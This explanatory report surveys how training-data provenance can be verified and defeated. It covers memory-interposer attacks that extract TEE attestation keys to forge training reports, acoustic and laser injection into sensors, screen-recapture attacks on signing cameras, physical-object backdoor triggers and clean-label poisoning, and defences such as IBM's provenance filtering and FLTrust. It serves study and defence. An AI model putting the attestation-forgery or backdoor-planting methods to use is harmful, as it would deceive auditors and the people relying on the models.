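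Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model with current techniques. Their paper's title includes the words "Proof of Training", but their method lets a developer prove how well a finished model performs on test text. The developer first commits to the model, and an auditor then chooses the text. The main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

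This stops a developer from adjusting the model to suit the test, but it doesn't establish what data the model was trained on. It is also unlikely to expose a backdoor, because the auditor doesn't know which trigger to include in the test text.

A full proof could allow later audits of private data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which a developer proves that committed weights came from committed data. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden dataset and get proofs that the answers are correct. They could check whether a known bad image was in the training set, for example, but they would have to know what to look for.

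### Forging the processor's signature

TEEs are therefore the most practical of these methods for proving exactly which data a large model was trained on. But in 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on them. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker places between a server's memory module and its slot.

WireTap affects servers with DDR4 memory that use Intel's SGX, an older TEE that protects individual programs. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that an attacker can build the interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. The researchers extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

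Battering RAM uses an even cheaper device, which costs less than €50 according to KU Leuven, the university where some of its developers work. Like WireTap, it targets DDR4 servers, but it affects AMD's SEV-SNP as well as SGX. WireTap only observes memory traffic, while Battering RAM redirects it. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this lets an attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay its earlier contents.

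TEE.fail extended the observation attack to the newer DDR5 memory and to TDX, which both Atlas and its 2026 successor use. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine. Someone who owns the server would have little difficulty doing this.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces these attacks largely to the way the processors encrypt memory. The same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can learn which encrypted values correspond to which data. SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in this memory, so an attacker can extract a key and sign any report with it.

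A dishonest developer with such a key could train on dataset B and sign a report saying that the approved code had trained on dataset A. The forged report would pass the same signature check as a genuine one. TEE.fail also showed that GPU work can run outside the protected environment and still pass Nvidia's attestation. Intel (2025) says Battering RAM gives an attacker read and write access to memory protected by SGX. An attacker could use that access to change training examples after the software had hashed them, so even a genuine report could be misleading.

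Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs weren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. Intel said it would not list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. It pointed out that some newer Xeon processors have an integrity mode that better protects against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory. Intel later said in a notice that TEE.fail did not change its position. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans to provide mitigations.

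Both training systems exclude physical attacks too, which leaves a serious gap if the verifier distrusts the developer and the developer owns the server.

### Checking who holds the machine

A full repair requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for them. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

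Newer proposals try to establish that the server is somewhere an attacker can't reach. In Sakurai's design, an organisation such as a cloud provider signs a certificate for the unique ID of each processor it manages. A verifier checks the ordinary attestation, then compares the processor ID in the attestation with the ID on the certificate. Someone who extracts a key from a server at home can't pass the key off as the cloud provider's, because the manufacturer's certificate ties it to the processor it came from. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.

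Intel now offers a similar scheme, called Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its processors. AMD lets registered cloud providers sign reports with keys that identify the provider. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations, and its members may visit a site to confirm where a machine is.

Physical security doesn't protect against attacks that use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, which extracts the secret a chip uses to derive its attestation key. An attacker who did this to a cloud provider's server could forge reports with an ID the provider had certified. A cautious verifier would have to reject reports from Milan processors, or rely on the provider to keep intruders away from the software that controls them.

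The ownership checks are most useful when a developer rents servers from a provider that has no stake in the model. A developer with its own data centre can certify its own processors, but the certificate only shows that the machines belong to the party the verifier doubts. Such a developer could also offer a training transcript, which a verifier can check by retraining segments on other hardware. The verifier would need to see the data, though, and could still miss a small backdoor.

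## Genuine sensors that record manipulated scenes

In *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), the artist Simon Weckert describes moving 99 second-hand smartphones around Berlin in a handcart. Google Maps estimates traffic speeds partly from the phones of people on the road, so the cart turned green streets red on the map, which could divert real drivers. Weckert didn't hack the phones or invent any data. Each phone had its own Google account and SIM card, according to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). Signing the phones' reports would not have helped Google, because every signature would have been genuine.

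Dua and colleagues call this kind of attack "physical data poisoning". They exclude it from their threat model, but argue that their TPM-based sensor board still makes it less likely. Someone who can't falsify the readings in software has to change what the sensor measures, and that takes physical effort.

### How much protection physical effort gives

Weckert's experience partly supports this argument. He spent more than a year finding phones to borrow or rent for a single day, and his traffic jam existed only where the cart was. Someone simulating phones on a computer could make a whole city look jammed on the map every night.

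But other people have since repeated the trick, once with only 20 phones. Dua and colleagues hoped their board would eventually cost $50, and at that price 20 boards would cost $1,000.

The physical effort of staging a scene protects a live traffic map better than a training set. The map recovers when the cart leaves, but a model can keep what it learned from the false readings. One setup can also produce many examples. A signing camera pointed at a television that shows a new picture every ten seconds can take 250 photographs in about 42 minutes.

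Some physical attacks take hardly any physical effort, because software can carry them out through a device's own loudspeaker.

### Sound that registers as movement

Phones and fitness trackers measure movement with an accelerometer, a chip that contains a tiny mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass shifts by a distance d, and the chip calculates the acceleration as a = −kd/m, where k is the stiffness of the springs and m is the mass. Sound can move the mass too. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, modelled the measured acceleration as

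ŝ(t) = s(t) + A₁A₀ cos(2πFt + φ)

Here s(t) is the real acceleration, and A₀, F and φ are the sound's amplitude, frequency and phase. A₁ describes how strongly the sound moves the mass, and it is greatest at the mass's resonant frequency, which was 2.9 kHz for one of the accelerometers tested. When this accelerometer was shaken at 70 Hz while a speaker 10 centimetres away played a 2.9 kHz tone, its output was the sum of the two vibrations.

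A well-designed chip filters out such rapid vibrations before it converts the signal to numbers. If the filter lets some of the tone through, the chip may sample too slowly to capture it and record a slower wave instead. For example, a chip that takes 100 readings per second would record a 2,901 Hz tone as a movement that repeats once per second. The tone can also overload the chip's amplifier. If the amplifier cuts off the peaks more on one side than on the other, the chip records a false steady acceleration.

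Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. Using sound, they could make 75% of them report false fluctuating movement and 65% report false steady acceleration. With a $5 speaker, they added steps to a Fitbit at a rate of 3,000 per hour. By playing a music file through a phone's own speaker, they also took control of an app that steers a toy car. An attacker could deliver such a file remotely, by email or on a web page that plays sound automatically.

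*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports that attackers often kept precise control of a motion sensor's output for only one or two seconds, and for 30 at most, because the sensor's sampling rate drifted. Even so, a brief false movement could be enough to falsify one training example.

Trippel and colleagues propose two software defences. A chip can take its readings at slightly random times, so the tone no longer produces a regular false wave. It can also take two readings half a sound cycle apart, which is about 0.17 milliseconds at 2.9 kHz. The real acceleration hardly changes in that time, but the tone's contribution changes sign, so averaging the two readings cancels that contribution. Neither defence removes the steady error from an overloaded amplifier, because that error is the same in every reading. Preventing it requires better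 hardware.

### Light, radio waves and altered circuits

Microphones can pick up light as sound. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) varied the brightness of a laser in step with a recording and aimed it at the microphones of voice-controlled devices. Five milliwatts, about as much as a laser pointer emits, was enough to control many smart-home devices, and about 60 milliwatts was enough for phones and tablets. The attack worked at up to 110 metres and through closed windows. If the microphones had signed their recordings, they would have signed these words too, although nobody had spoken them in the room.

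The survey *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares how practical such attacks are. Sound has worked against motion sensors from up to 7.7 metres away, but the attacker usually needs to know the sensor's resonant frequency. Radio attacks often work only within 10 centimetres, and some need more than $10,000 of equipment. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026), however, says that radio attackers can use off-the-shelf equipment and don't need specialised knowledge. Both accounts can be right, because laboratory signal generators and amplifiers are expensive off-the-shelf products.

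Short range matters less when the attacker contributes the data. Someone who owns the sensor can put the speaker or antenna right beside it and try different frequencies for as long as they like.

Manufacturers don't usually look for these weaknesses. According to Xiao and colleagues, accuracy tests mainly use the kind of signal a sensor is meant to measure, and datasheets don't cover its response to anything else. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed that someone in the supply chain could add such a weakness deliberately. They altered the analogue circuits of 14 sensors so that an outside signal, such as ultrasound or a laser, would make them report false values. Some of the altered circuits respond only to a signal of the right frequency and strength that lasts longer than a typical factory test, so the test won't trigger them. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the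 time on average, and the sensors behaved almost normally before activation. Attestation wouldn't reveal the alteration, because it doesn't change the sensor's software or keys.

### Photographs of screens

A signing camera can record a false scene even if no one has tampered with its circuits. In a recapture attack, someone uses the camera to photograph a fake picture on a screen or in print. In the Nikon forgeries, by contrast, the camera signed a picture it hadn't taken.

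*Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who edits a wallet out of a photograph, shows the result on a television, and photographs the screen with a secure camera. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes protecting the whole path from a camera's image sensor to its signing hardware. That would stop an attacker from feeding a fake video into the camera's circuits, but it wouldn't stop the television attack, because light from the screen enters through the lens like any other light.

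People are bad at spotting recaptures. Liu and colleagues explained the difference to 43 adults, then showed them eight original photographs and eight photographs of high-quality televisions. The participants classified 50.15% correctly, almost exactly what guessing would achieve. The detection and false-alarm rates elsewhere in the paper imply about 44%, slightly worse than guessing.

Liu and colleagues therefore had the camera measure depth. Some phones have a time-of-flight sensor, which emits light and times its return. If the light returns after time t, the object is ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. The phone includes these distances in the picture's provenance record. Software later estimates the scene's depth from the picture alone and compares the estimate with the measured distances. A living room shown on a television appears several metres deep, but the sensor measures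 a flat panel, so the software flags the picture. It doesn't flag a picture of a real wall, because both the estimate and the measurement are flat.

They tested the method on 78 recaptured scenes and 44 genuine ones:

| | iPhone 14 Pro | Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Recaptures detected | 94.81% | 74.03% |
| Genuine scenes wrongly flagged | 0.02% as printed, probably about 2% | 17.78% |
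| Average analysis time per photograph | 69 seconds | 4 seconds |

The printed 0.02% can't be right, because one false alarm among 44 scenes would be more than 2%. The figure is probably the fraction 0.02 mislabeled as a percentage.

Even with a 2% false-positive rate, checking a large dataset this way would be slow and would flag many genuine photographs. If a developer collected 100,000 signed iPhone photographs, 100 of them recaptures, the software would catch about 95 recaptures but also flag about 2,000 genuine photographs. At 69 seconds per photograph, the analysis would take one machine 80 days. With less detailed depth maps, the iPhone version took only three seconds per photograph, but it wrongly flagged 17.78% of the genuine scenes.

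An attacker can also choose which phone to use. To get 250 recaptures past these checks, they would have to submit about 4,800 from the iPhone but only about 960 from the Samsung. If they had a copy of the software, they could test their pictures first and submit only the ones that passed.

Liu and colleagues exclude 3D-printed props, which have real depth, and anything beyond the depth sensor's range of about 8 metres. The method also can't distinguish a flat object from a picture of one. For example, it can't tell a real contract from an altered one shown on a screen. This could be a problem for someone collecting close-ups of traffic signs, which are also flat.

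Camera makers have started to offer similar checks. Sony acknowledges in *Camera Authenticity Solution* that a digital signature alone can't show whether a camera photographed a real subject or a monitor. As of May 2026, ten of its cameras could sign still images, and Sony says they capture depth information along the same optical axis as the picture. News organisations can check this information on Sony's paid validation site. Sony describes the check as highly accurate but gives no error rates, so its accuracy is hard to compare with the phone results.

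### Sunglasses as a backdoor trigger

Depth measurements don't help if the scene is real. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in face-recognition models using ordinary objects. They used a Samsung phone to take 535 photographs of ten volunteers without any of the objects and 2,670 of them wearing one of seven objects. For each attack, they chose one object as the trigger and one volunteer as the target. They labelled photographs of people wearing that object with the target's name and mixed them with correctly labelled photographs.

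The trained model recognised most people correctly until someone put on the trigger, when it identified them as the target. These are the results for one type of model, with a quarter of the training data poisoned:

| Trigger | Attack success | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% |
| Outline tattoo | 99% | 99% |
| Filled-in tattoo | 99% | 99% |
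| White tape | 98% | 98% |
| Bandana | 98% | 100% |
| Earrings | 69% | 92% |

Earrings worked badly because the models relied most on the middle of the face. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

An attacker needs to poison an estimated 15 to 25% of the training data, which is far more than most contributors could supply. But in a test of a weaker attack, the attacker supplied photographs of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset and poisoned a quarter of those photographs. Sunglasses still worked every time, and white tape worked 68% of the time.

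Four existing defences performed poorly. Neural Cleanse looks for a small change that would make a model give the same answer for any input. It detected the backdoor in 60% of the models with a dot-sticker trigger, but in only 10% of those with sunglasses and none of those with a bandana. Another defence found about 40% of the poisoned photographs, but removing them and retraining the model reduced the attack's success by less than two percentage points. Wenger and colleagues think these methods fail because a model processes real objects much like the rest of a photograph, whereas artificial patterns stand out.

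Requiring signed photographs would make this attack take more work. Wenger and colleagues found that they could paste pictures of sunglasses or a bandana into the training photographs, and the trained model would still respond to the real objects. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) also photographed a mug from several angles and inserted it into training images at different sizes and positions, so that a model for locating objects would respond to it almost anywhere in a picture. Signatures would make such edits detectable, so the attacker would have to photograph the real objects instead, as Dua and colleagues' argument predicts. However, Wenger and colleagues did that with only ten volunteers and one phone.

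*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that physical triggers are also sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality, though newer attacks tolerate more variation. Defences have also improved. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method that lists the most likely triggers in a compromised model, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The true trigger was among its top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

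### Poisoning with correct labels

Someone who checked the names on Wenger and colleagues' photographs could have found the mislabeled ones. The same check can't detect clean-label poisoning, because every label is correct.

One well-known method, which Han and colleagues list among the standard attacks, is feature collision. The attacker starts with a correctly labelled picture b, perhaps of a dog, and wants the finished model to mistake a particular picture t, perhaps of a fish, for a dog. They look for a picture x that makes this sum as small as possible:

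‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of numbers a model uses to represent x internally. The first term brings the model's representation of x close to that of the fish, while the second keeps x looking like the original dog to a person. The number β sets the balance between them. A model trained on x with the label "dog" may then also classify the fish as a dog.

Signing makes this method harder, because the attacker has to alter the picture's pixels. They could photograph the altered picture on a screen, but this might spoil the small changes the attack depends on.

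An attacker can also mislead a model without altering any pixels. Suppose a contributor photographs real speed-limit signs, each with a yellow sticker on it, and labels them all correctly. If the sticker never appears on other signs, the model may learn to associate it with speed limits. The attack is likely to be weaker than one with false labels, because the model can learn to recognise the signs without using the sticker. *HalluProbe* (2026) also notes that clean-label backdoors, which use correct labels, are generally less effective than backdoors with false labels but harder to notice.

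Sensor readings are open to the same kind of attack. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes vehicles that jointly train a model to detect malicious activity. The attacker takes records that are correctly labelled benign and changes some of their values to ones typical of malicious records. The model learns to treat those values as harmless, so it misses real attacks that contain them. The attack became more successful as more vehicles took part, while accuracy on ordinary data stayed nearly constant.

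In that study, the attacker changed the records, which a proof of execution like SLAPP's could prevent. But an attacker who could make a vehicle produce those values during harmless operation wouldn't need to change the records. They would then be authentic, and their labels would be correct.

### Sensors that test what they receive

A sensor that emits a signal and measures the echo can check whether the echo came from that signal. A phone's depth sensor already does most of what this requires. Xiao and colleagues list randomised pulses among the known defences and rate their cost as low.

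Suppose a sensor randomly sends or skips each pulse, with equal probability. An attacker who transmits false echoes has to guess which pulses it will skip, because an echo without a pulse would reveal the attack. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is about one in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰). An attacker with fast enough equipment might instead detect each pulse and respond to it.

This check can't detect a fake object that reflects the sensor's own pulses, such as a 3D-printed prop. It also doesn't apply directly to sensors that only receive signals, such as microphones, or to most thermometers and accelerometers.

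### When several sensors agree

A more general defence is to compare independent sensors. Dua and colleagues describe a scheme from earlier research that accepts a reading only if at least t + 1 nearby sensors agree on it, so an attacker who controls up to t sensors can't get a false reading accepted. But Weckert's 99 phones could have satisfied this rule for any t up to 98.

Systems that rate contributors by reputation have a similar weakness. According to Dua and colleagues, these systems catch faulty sensors more easily than malicious ones, because a malicious contributor can avoid sending readings that stand out.

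Combining different kinds of sensor provides better evidence than relying on one kind, because the same trick is less likely to work on all of them. A roadside camera would have shown that Weckert's traffic jam contained no cars. Even using different models of the same kind of sensor can help, since different models of motion sensor usually have different resonant frequencies. But Xiao and colleagues warn that interference through a shared power supply can reach every sensor connected to it.

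The way a system combines its sensors can also undo the benefit of having several. A common approach is to give more weight to sensors that seem more precise:

weight of sensor i = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

Here σ is each sensor's expected error. Suppose a car estimates its position from GPS, with an expected error of 1 metre, and from two other sensors, with expected errors of 10 metres each. GPS then gets 98% of the weight, so an attacker who shifts the GPS position by 50 metres shifts the combined estimate by 49 metres. Xiao and colleagues describe an attack on a self-driving system that exploited this kind of imbalance. When measurements from the laser scanner and motion sensors became uncertain, the system relied mainly on GPS, and an attacker could control its position estimate with false GPS signals.

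### Limiting each contributor's share

A developer can also limit how much data each contributor may add. If an attack needs n poisoned examples and the developer accepts at most m from each device, the attacker needs at least n/m devices. With a limit of ten, 250 examples would take 25 devices. These would cost $7,500 with Dua and colleagues' $300 boards, or $1,250 at the $50 price they hoped for. Weckert borrowed and rented nearly four times as many phones.

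A limit on photographs per device is more effective against attacks that need a large share of the data. Poisoning 15% of 10,000 photographs, as in the face-recognition attack, would take 150 devices if each could contribute only ten. But to enforce the limit, the developer has to tell devices apart, which the Pixel's single-use keys are designed to prevent. A strict limit would also discard useful data from places where only a few people contribute.

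For traffic data, the developer could count phones that stay close together as one vehicle. Weckert's cart would then have counted as one slow vehicle, and so would a bus full of passengers. Google may already do something related, since it told Weckert that it could distinguish cars from motorcycles in some regions, though it joked that it hadn't yet worked out wagons (Android Authority, 2020). An attacker could get around the clustering rule by giving the phones to friends on separate bicycles, but that would take many more helpers.

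### Errors without an attacker

Weckert got his idea at a May Day demonstration in Berlin, when he noticed that Google Maps was showing a huge traffic jam around him although there were no cars nearby. Nobody had caused the error deliberately. The demonstrators' phones and locations were genuine, and the error came from assuming that a crowd of slow phones meant a queue of cars.

Sensors can also become less accurate over time. Suppose the thermometer on tank 4 at the chemical plant reads 0.2 °C higher each month, so after a year it is 2.4 °C too high. Averaging many readings reduces random errors but leaves this one unchanged:

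average of n readings ≈ true temperature + b + random error of about σ/√n

Here b is the constant error and σ is the typical random error of one reading. If σ is 1 °C, averaging 10,000 readings at the end of the year reduces the random error to 0.01 °C, but b is still 2.4 °C. Adding more thermometers of the same model may not help if they all drift in the same direction. The plant needs to compare its thermometers with a reference thermometer from time to time. Signed records show which thermometer took each reading and when, so the plant can correct old readings once it knows how the error grew.

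Poor calibration can make a sensor's readings wrong from the start. The Samsung phone's depth sensor came without factory calibration to its main camera, so Liu and colleagues had to align the two by hand. They think this and the type of depth sensor contributed to the phone's worse results. A sensor's position can also cause errors. Xiao and colleagues learned from developers that vibration sensors at certain places on a circuit board gave inaccurate readings because the board resonated.

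People who label data also make honest mistakes. Zeng and colleagues' annotators, for example, rejected some clean images. Scattered mistakes usually do less harm than poisoning, because they don't all push the model towards the same wrong answer. But if the plant's engineers use the manual for a different tank and label every reading below 80 °C as normal, their mistakes will push the model in one direction, as an attacker's would.

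Finally, accurate and correctly labelled data can still be unrepresentative. Six of Wenger and colleagues' ten volunteers were white, three were Asian and one was Black. That was enough to test whether a bandana could trigger a backdoor, but a face-recognition model trained only on their photographs might work poorly for many other people. Signatures could confirm that all the photographs were genuine, but the developer would still have to photograph more people.

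## Using trusted data to filter the rest: IBM's provenance defence

A signature shows which readings came from the same sensor, though not whether the sensor recorded a genuine scene. An attacker can usually reach only some of the sensors, so poisoned examples tend to come from the same few sources. In 2017, Baracaldo and colleagues at IBM Research built a defence on this idea. They group the training data by source and test whether the model improves when they leave one source out.

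The team developed the method further in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues). In the paper's example, a regulator installs gas sensors around factories and trains a model to learn how each chemical affects air quality. Each sensor signs its readings with a PUF. A factory manager can release a harmful chemical beside the sensors on days when the city's air is clean, so the model learns that the chemical does no harm, even though every reading is accurate and correctly signed. But the manager can do this at only one factory, so the misleading pattern appears only in data from that factory's sensors.

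Both papers assume that nobody can forge the provenance records, and rely on PUFs, trusted computing or blockchains to prevent forgery. Some records are reliable without special hardware. For example, someone who misreports a credit card transaction can't change which account the bank posted it to, so a developer training a fraud detector can group transactions by account.

### Leaving out one source at a time

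The simpler version of the defence needs a trusted set on which to test models. The developer groups the remaining data by device, account, location or firmware version, depending on what an attacker is likely to control. For each group D, the developer then does the following:

1. Train one model on all the untrusted data that is still in use.
2. Train another model on the same data without D.
3. Measure the accuracy of both models on the trusted set.
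4. If the model trained without D is more accurate, flag D as suspicious and delete it before testing the next group.

An older defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), does much the same with individual examples. One poisoned example among a thousand may change the model too little to detect, whereas all the examples from one compromised device have a larger combined effect. Grouping examples by device also saves computation. If 12 devices supply 100 examples each, RONI has to retrain the model at least 1,200 times, while the provenance defence retrains it only about 12 times.

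### Testing without a trusted set

When no trusted data is available, the developer randomly divides each source's data between a training set and an evaluation set. The developer then trains models with and without a source's data, as before, and compares them on the evaluation set with that source's data removed. Otherwise, data from a compromised source could distort the test of that source.

Baracaldo and colleagues demonstrate the problem with logistic regression, a simple model that here divides a line at one point. They drew 200 legitimate values of x from a bell curve centred on zero and gave each a label of 0 or 1, with

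P(label = 1) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The correct boundary is therefore x = 0. A compromised source added 10 examples at x = 10 and 20 at x = 1, all labelled 0, which moved the model's boundary to 2.84. Removing them from the training set moved the boundary back to −0.20, which is close to correct, but the measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%.

The accuracy fell because the evaluation set still contained some of the false examples at x = 1, and the repaired model no longer predicted their false labels. When the researchers removed the source's data from the evaluation set as well, the accuracy rose to 93%, which revealed that the source was poisoned. A developer who suspects some of the training data needs provenance records to tell which evaluation data came from the same source.

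### What the 2017 experiments found

The researchers tested the version with a trusted set on support vector machines, models that learn a boundary between two classes. In the main experiment, ten devices were honest and two sent only poisoned data, 200 examples in all. With no defence, the attack lowered accuracy by about 20%. The provenance defence needed about 120 trusted examples before it helped, and filtered almost perfectly with 280. RONI performed poorly even with larger trusted sets.

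A set of 280 trusted examples is large for this task, because each example has only two features. A developer might do well by training on the trusted examples alone, but the paper doesn't test this. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, the defence worked nearly perfectly with 150 trusted examples, more than the 120 examples in the training set.

The researchers also varied the number of compromised devices and how much data each device supplied. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

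| Examples per device | Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Provenance defence | Perfect filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| 70 | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 72.0% | 92.6% |

With 50 examples per device and 10% of devices compromised, the defence did more harm than the poison it removed, probably because it deleted data from honest devices. The rule flags a source if accuracy improves at all without it, and leaving out honest data can slightly improve accuracy by chance.

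The paper's text and table give different results once half the devices are compromised. According to the text, neither defence can then improve the model, but in the table the provenance defence raises accuracy from 50%, no better than guessing, to between 67% and 83%. These results could both be correct, since the text describes an experiment with 100 examples per device and the table covers 10, 50 and 70, but the paper doesn't explain why such a large benefit would disappear between 70 and 100. The team repeated the experiment for the follow-up paper with 100 examples per device and a more careful rule for flagging sources, and the defence helped even with 70% of devices compromised.

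### Fewer false alarms, and sources that collude

Under the new rule, the developer first measures how much honest data affects the model's accuracy. The developer trains models with and without a batch of trusted examples the size of one source's contribution, records the change in accuracy, and repeats this with other batches. In experiments, Baracaldo and colleagues did this 20 times and flagged a source only if removing it improved accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest sources would still be flagged. Raising the threshold would keep more honest sources but also more poisoned data.

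*GradSentry* (2026) reports that clustering-based filters for language-model data may also mark clean examples as suspicious, even when the dataset contains no poison. A developer who doesn't know whether the data has been poisoned therefore needs to know how the filter behaves on clean data.

The version without a trusted set tolerates less poisoning. In the follow-up's test on handwritten digits, it improved the model when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but at 25% it was no better than having no defence.

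Two sources can also defeat this version by working together, a problem the 2017 paper leaves to future work. In an example from the follow-up, device A supplies 40 points at x = 5 and device B supplies 40 at x = 2.5, all falsely labelled 0. Together they push the boundary to 4.54. Removing A moves the boundary back towards zero, so the model disagrees with B's false labels in the evaluation set. Measured accuracy falls from 89% to 78%, which makes A look honest. B can use a similar trick to make an honest device look compromised.

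B's own data still looks suspicious, so the researchers suggest retesting every device whenever the defence flags one. The number of tests then grows with the square of the number of devices, so 1,000 devices might need up to about a million tests instead of a thousand. Testing the most suspicious devices first would usually reduce this.

One source among thousands may also hardly affect the model, so the researchers train small models on 10 to 20 randomly chosen sources, with and without the source in question, and average the results over several trials. This is practical for a small classifier and a few thousand sensors. But the images in LAION-400M come from millions of domains, and training a large image model several times for each domain would take too much compute.

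### Poison that doesn't lower accuracy

The provenance defence flags sources that make the model less accurate, so it can miss a well-made backdoor. If nobody in the trusted set wears the sunglasses that triggered Wenger and colleagues' backdoor, the model is equally accurate on that set with and without the poisoned photographs, and the defence doesn't flag their source.

According to the follow-up paper, developers can choose a different measure of performance to match the attacker's goal. A developer who suspected that sunglasses were the trigger could add images of people wearing them to the trusted set, but the defence would then depend on that guess being right.

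### How far a small verified sample can go

The IBM experiments used fairly large trusted sets. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) examines what a much smaller trusted set could achieve in theory, even if most of the other data is false. In the paper's semi-verified model, a learner receives n data points, of which an unknown fraction α is real. The rest can be anything, including data that an adversary chose after seeing the real points. The learner also receives k verified points, which are guaranteed to come from the same distribution as the real ones.

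Without the verified points, the task is impossible when half or more of the data is false. Suppose half of a plant's thermometers are accurate and an attacker makes the other half report the same pattern of temperatures, but 10 °C lower. No calculation on the readings can show which half is accurate. A learner can still return both answers. Charikar and colleagues prove that for many problems an efficient algorithm can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is approximately right, which they call list-decodable learning.

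A few verified points are then enough to identify the right answer. The number needed grows only logarithmically with the list's length, so doubling the list adds a roughly constant number of points. At the plant, an engineer with a reference thermometer could identify the right answer by checking a single tank.

The approximate answer can still be some way off. For estimating an average, the error is roughly

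σ / √α

where σ is a limit on how widely the real data spreads in any direction. This leaves out constants and slowly growing factors. If a tenth of the data is real, the error is about 3.2σ, and collecting more data of the same quality doesn't reduce it, because false points can always hide close to the real ones.

For a single temperature, ignoring the untrusted data would be better, since averaging 100 verified readings gives an error of only about 0.1σ. The method becomes useful when each data point consists of many numbers, as an image does. Averaging k verified points of d numbers each gives an error of about σ√(d/k). With 100 points of 10,000 numbers each, that is 10σ, about three times the method's error given above.

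*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that earlier algorithms could produce only inaccurate lists, so semi-verified learners built on them were inaccurate too. It adds that the best way to combine a little trusted data with a lot of untrusted data was still unknown.

Even a perfect solution wouldn't rule out backdoors. The guarantees concern how well a model fits the real data, and a secret trigger normally doesn't appear in that data. A model can therefore meet the guarantees and still misbehave when an input contains the trigger.

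### FLTrust: a reference held by the server

In federated learning, the developer never sees the devices' data and so cannot inspect or group it. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) instead gives the server its own small, clean dataset, called the root dataset, which has 100 examples in most of the paper's experiments.

In every round, the server trains the current model on the root dataset, just as each device trains it on its own data. This produces the server's update g₀, a list of changes to the model's weights. The server compares each device's update gᵢ with its own and gives it a trust score:

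TSᵢ = max(0, cos θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the angle between the two updates. An update in the same direction as the server's scores 1, one at 60 degrees scores 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more scores 0. The server then combines the updates:

g = Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ

Multiplying each update by ‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖ gives it the same length as the server's. If a compromised smart meter sent a greatly enlarged update to outweigh the honest ones, the server would shrink it to that length, and ignore it if it pointed the wrong way.

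Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with attackers controlling 20 of 100 devices. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a model trained with ordinary averaging misclassified 16% of test images when there was no attack. Under an attack designed to defeat FLTrust, the error rate was 20% with FLTrust, 82% with a defence that takes the median of the devices' updates, and 90% with ordinary averaging. FLTrust withstood such attacks when attackers controlled roughly 40% to 60% of the devices, depending on the dataset.

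FLTrust also reduced the success rate of one backdoor attack to 3% or less on all six datasets. That attack works by sending greatly enlarged updates, so the rescaling removes its main advantage. The result is weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who sends backdoored updates of normal size.

Unlike the IBM papers, the FLTrust paper tests whether the trusted data would have been enough by itself. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a model trained only on the 100 root examples misclassified 21% of test images, while FLTrust, which also used the untrusted devices, misclassified 5%.

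The root dataset has to be representative as well as clean. In the same experiment, FLTrust's error stayed at or below 8% under every attack when 40% of the root examples showed the same digit. When 80% showed the same digit, the attack designed for FLTrust raised the error to 90%, although every root example was genuine and correctly labelled. *XFED* (2026) confirms that a biased root dataset lowers FLTrust's accuracy and makes it easier to attack. *KeTS* (2025) reports a related weakness when the devices' data differ greatly, because the root dataset can't resemble all of their data.

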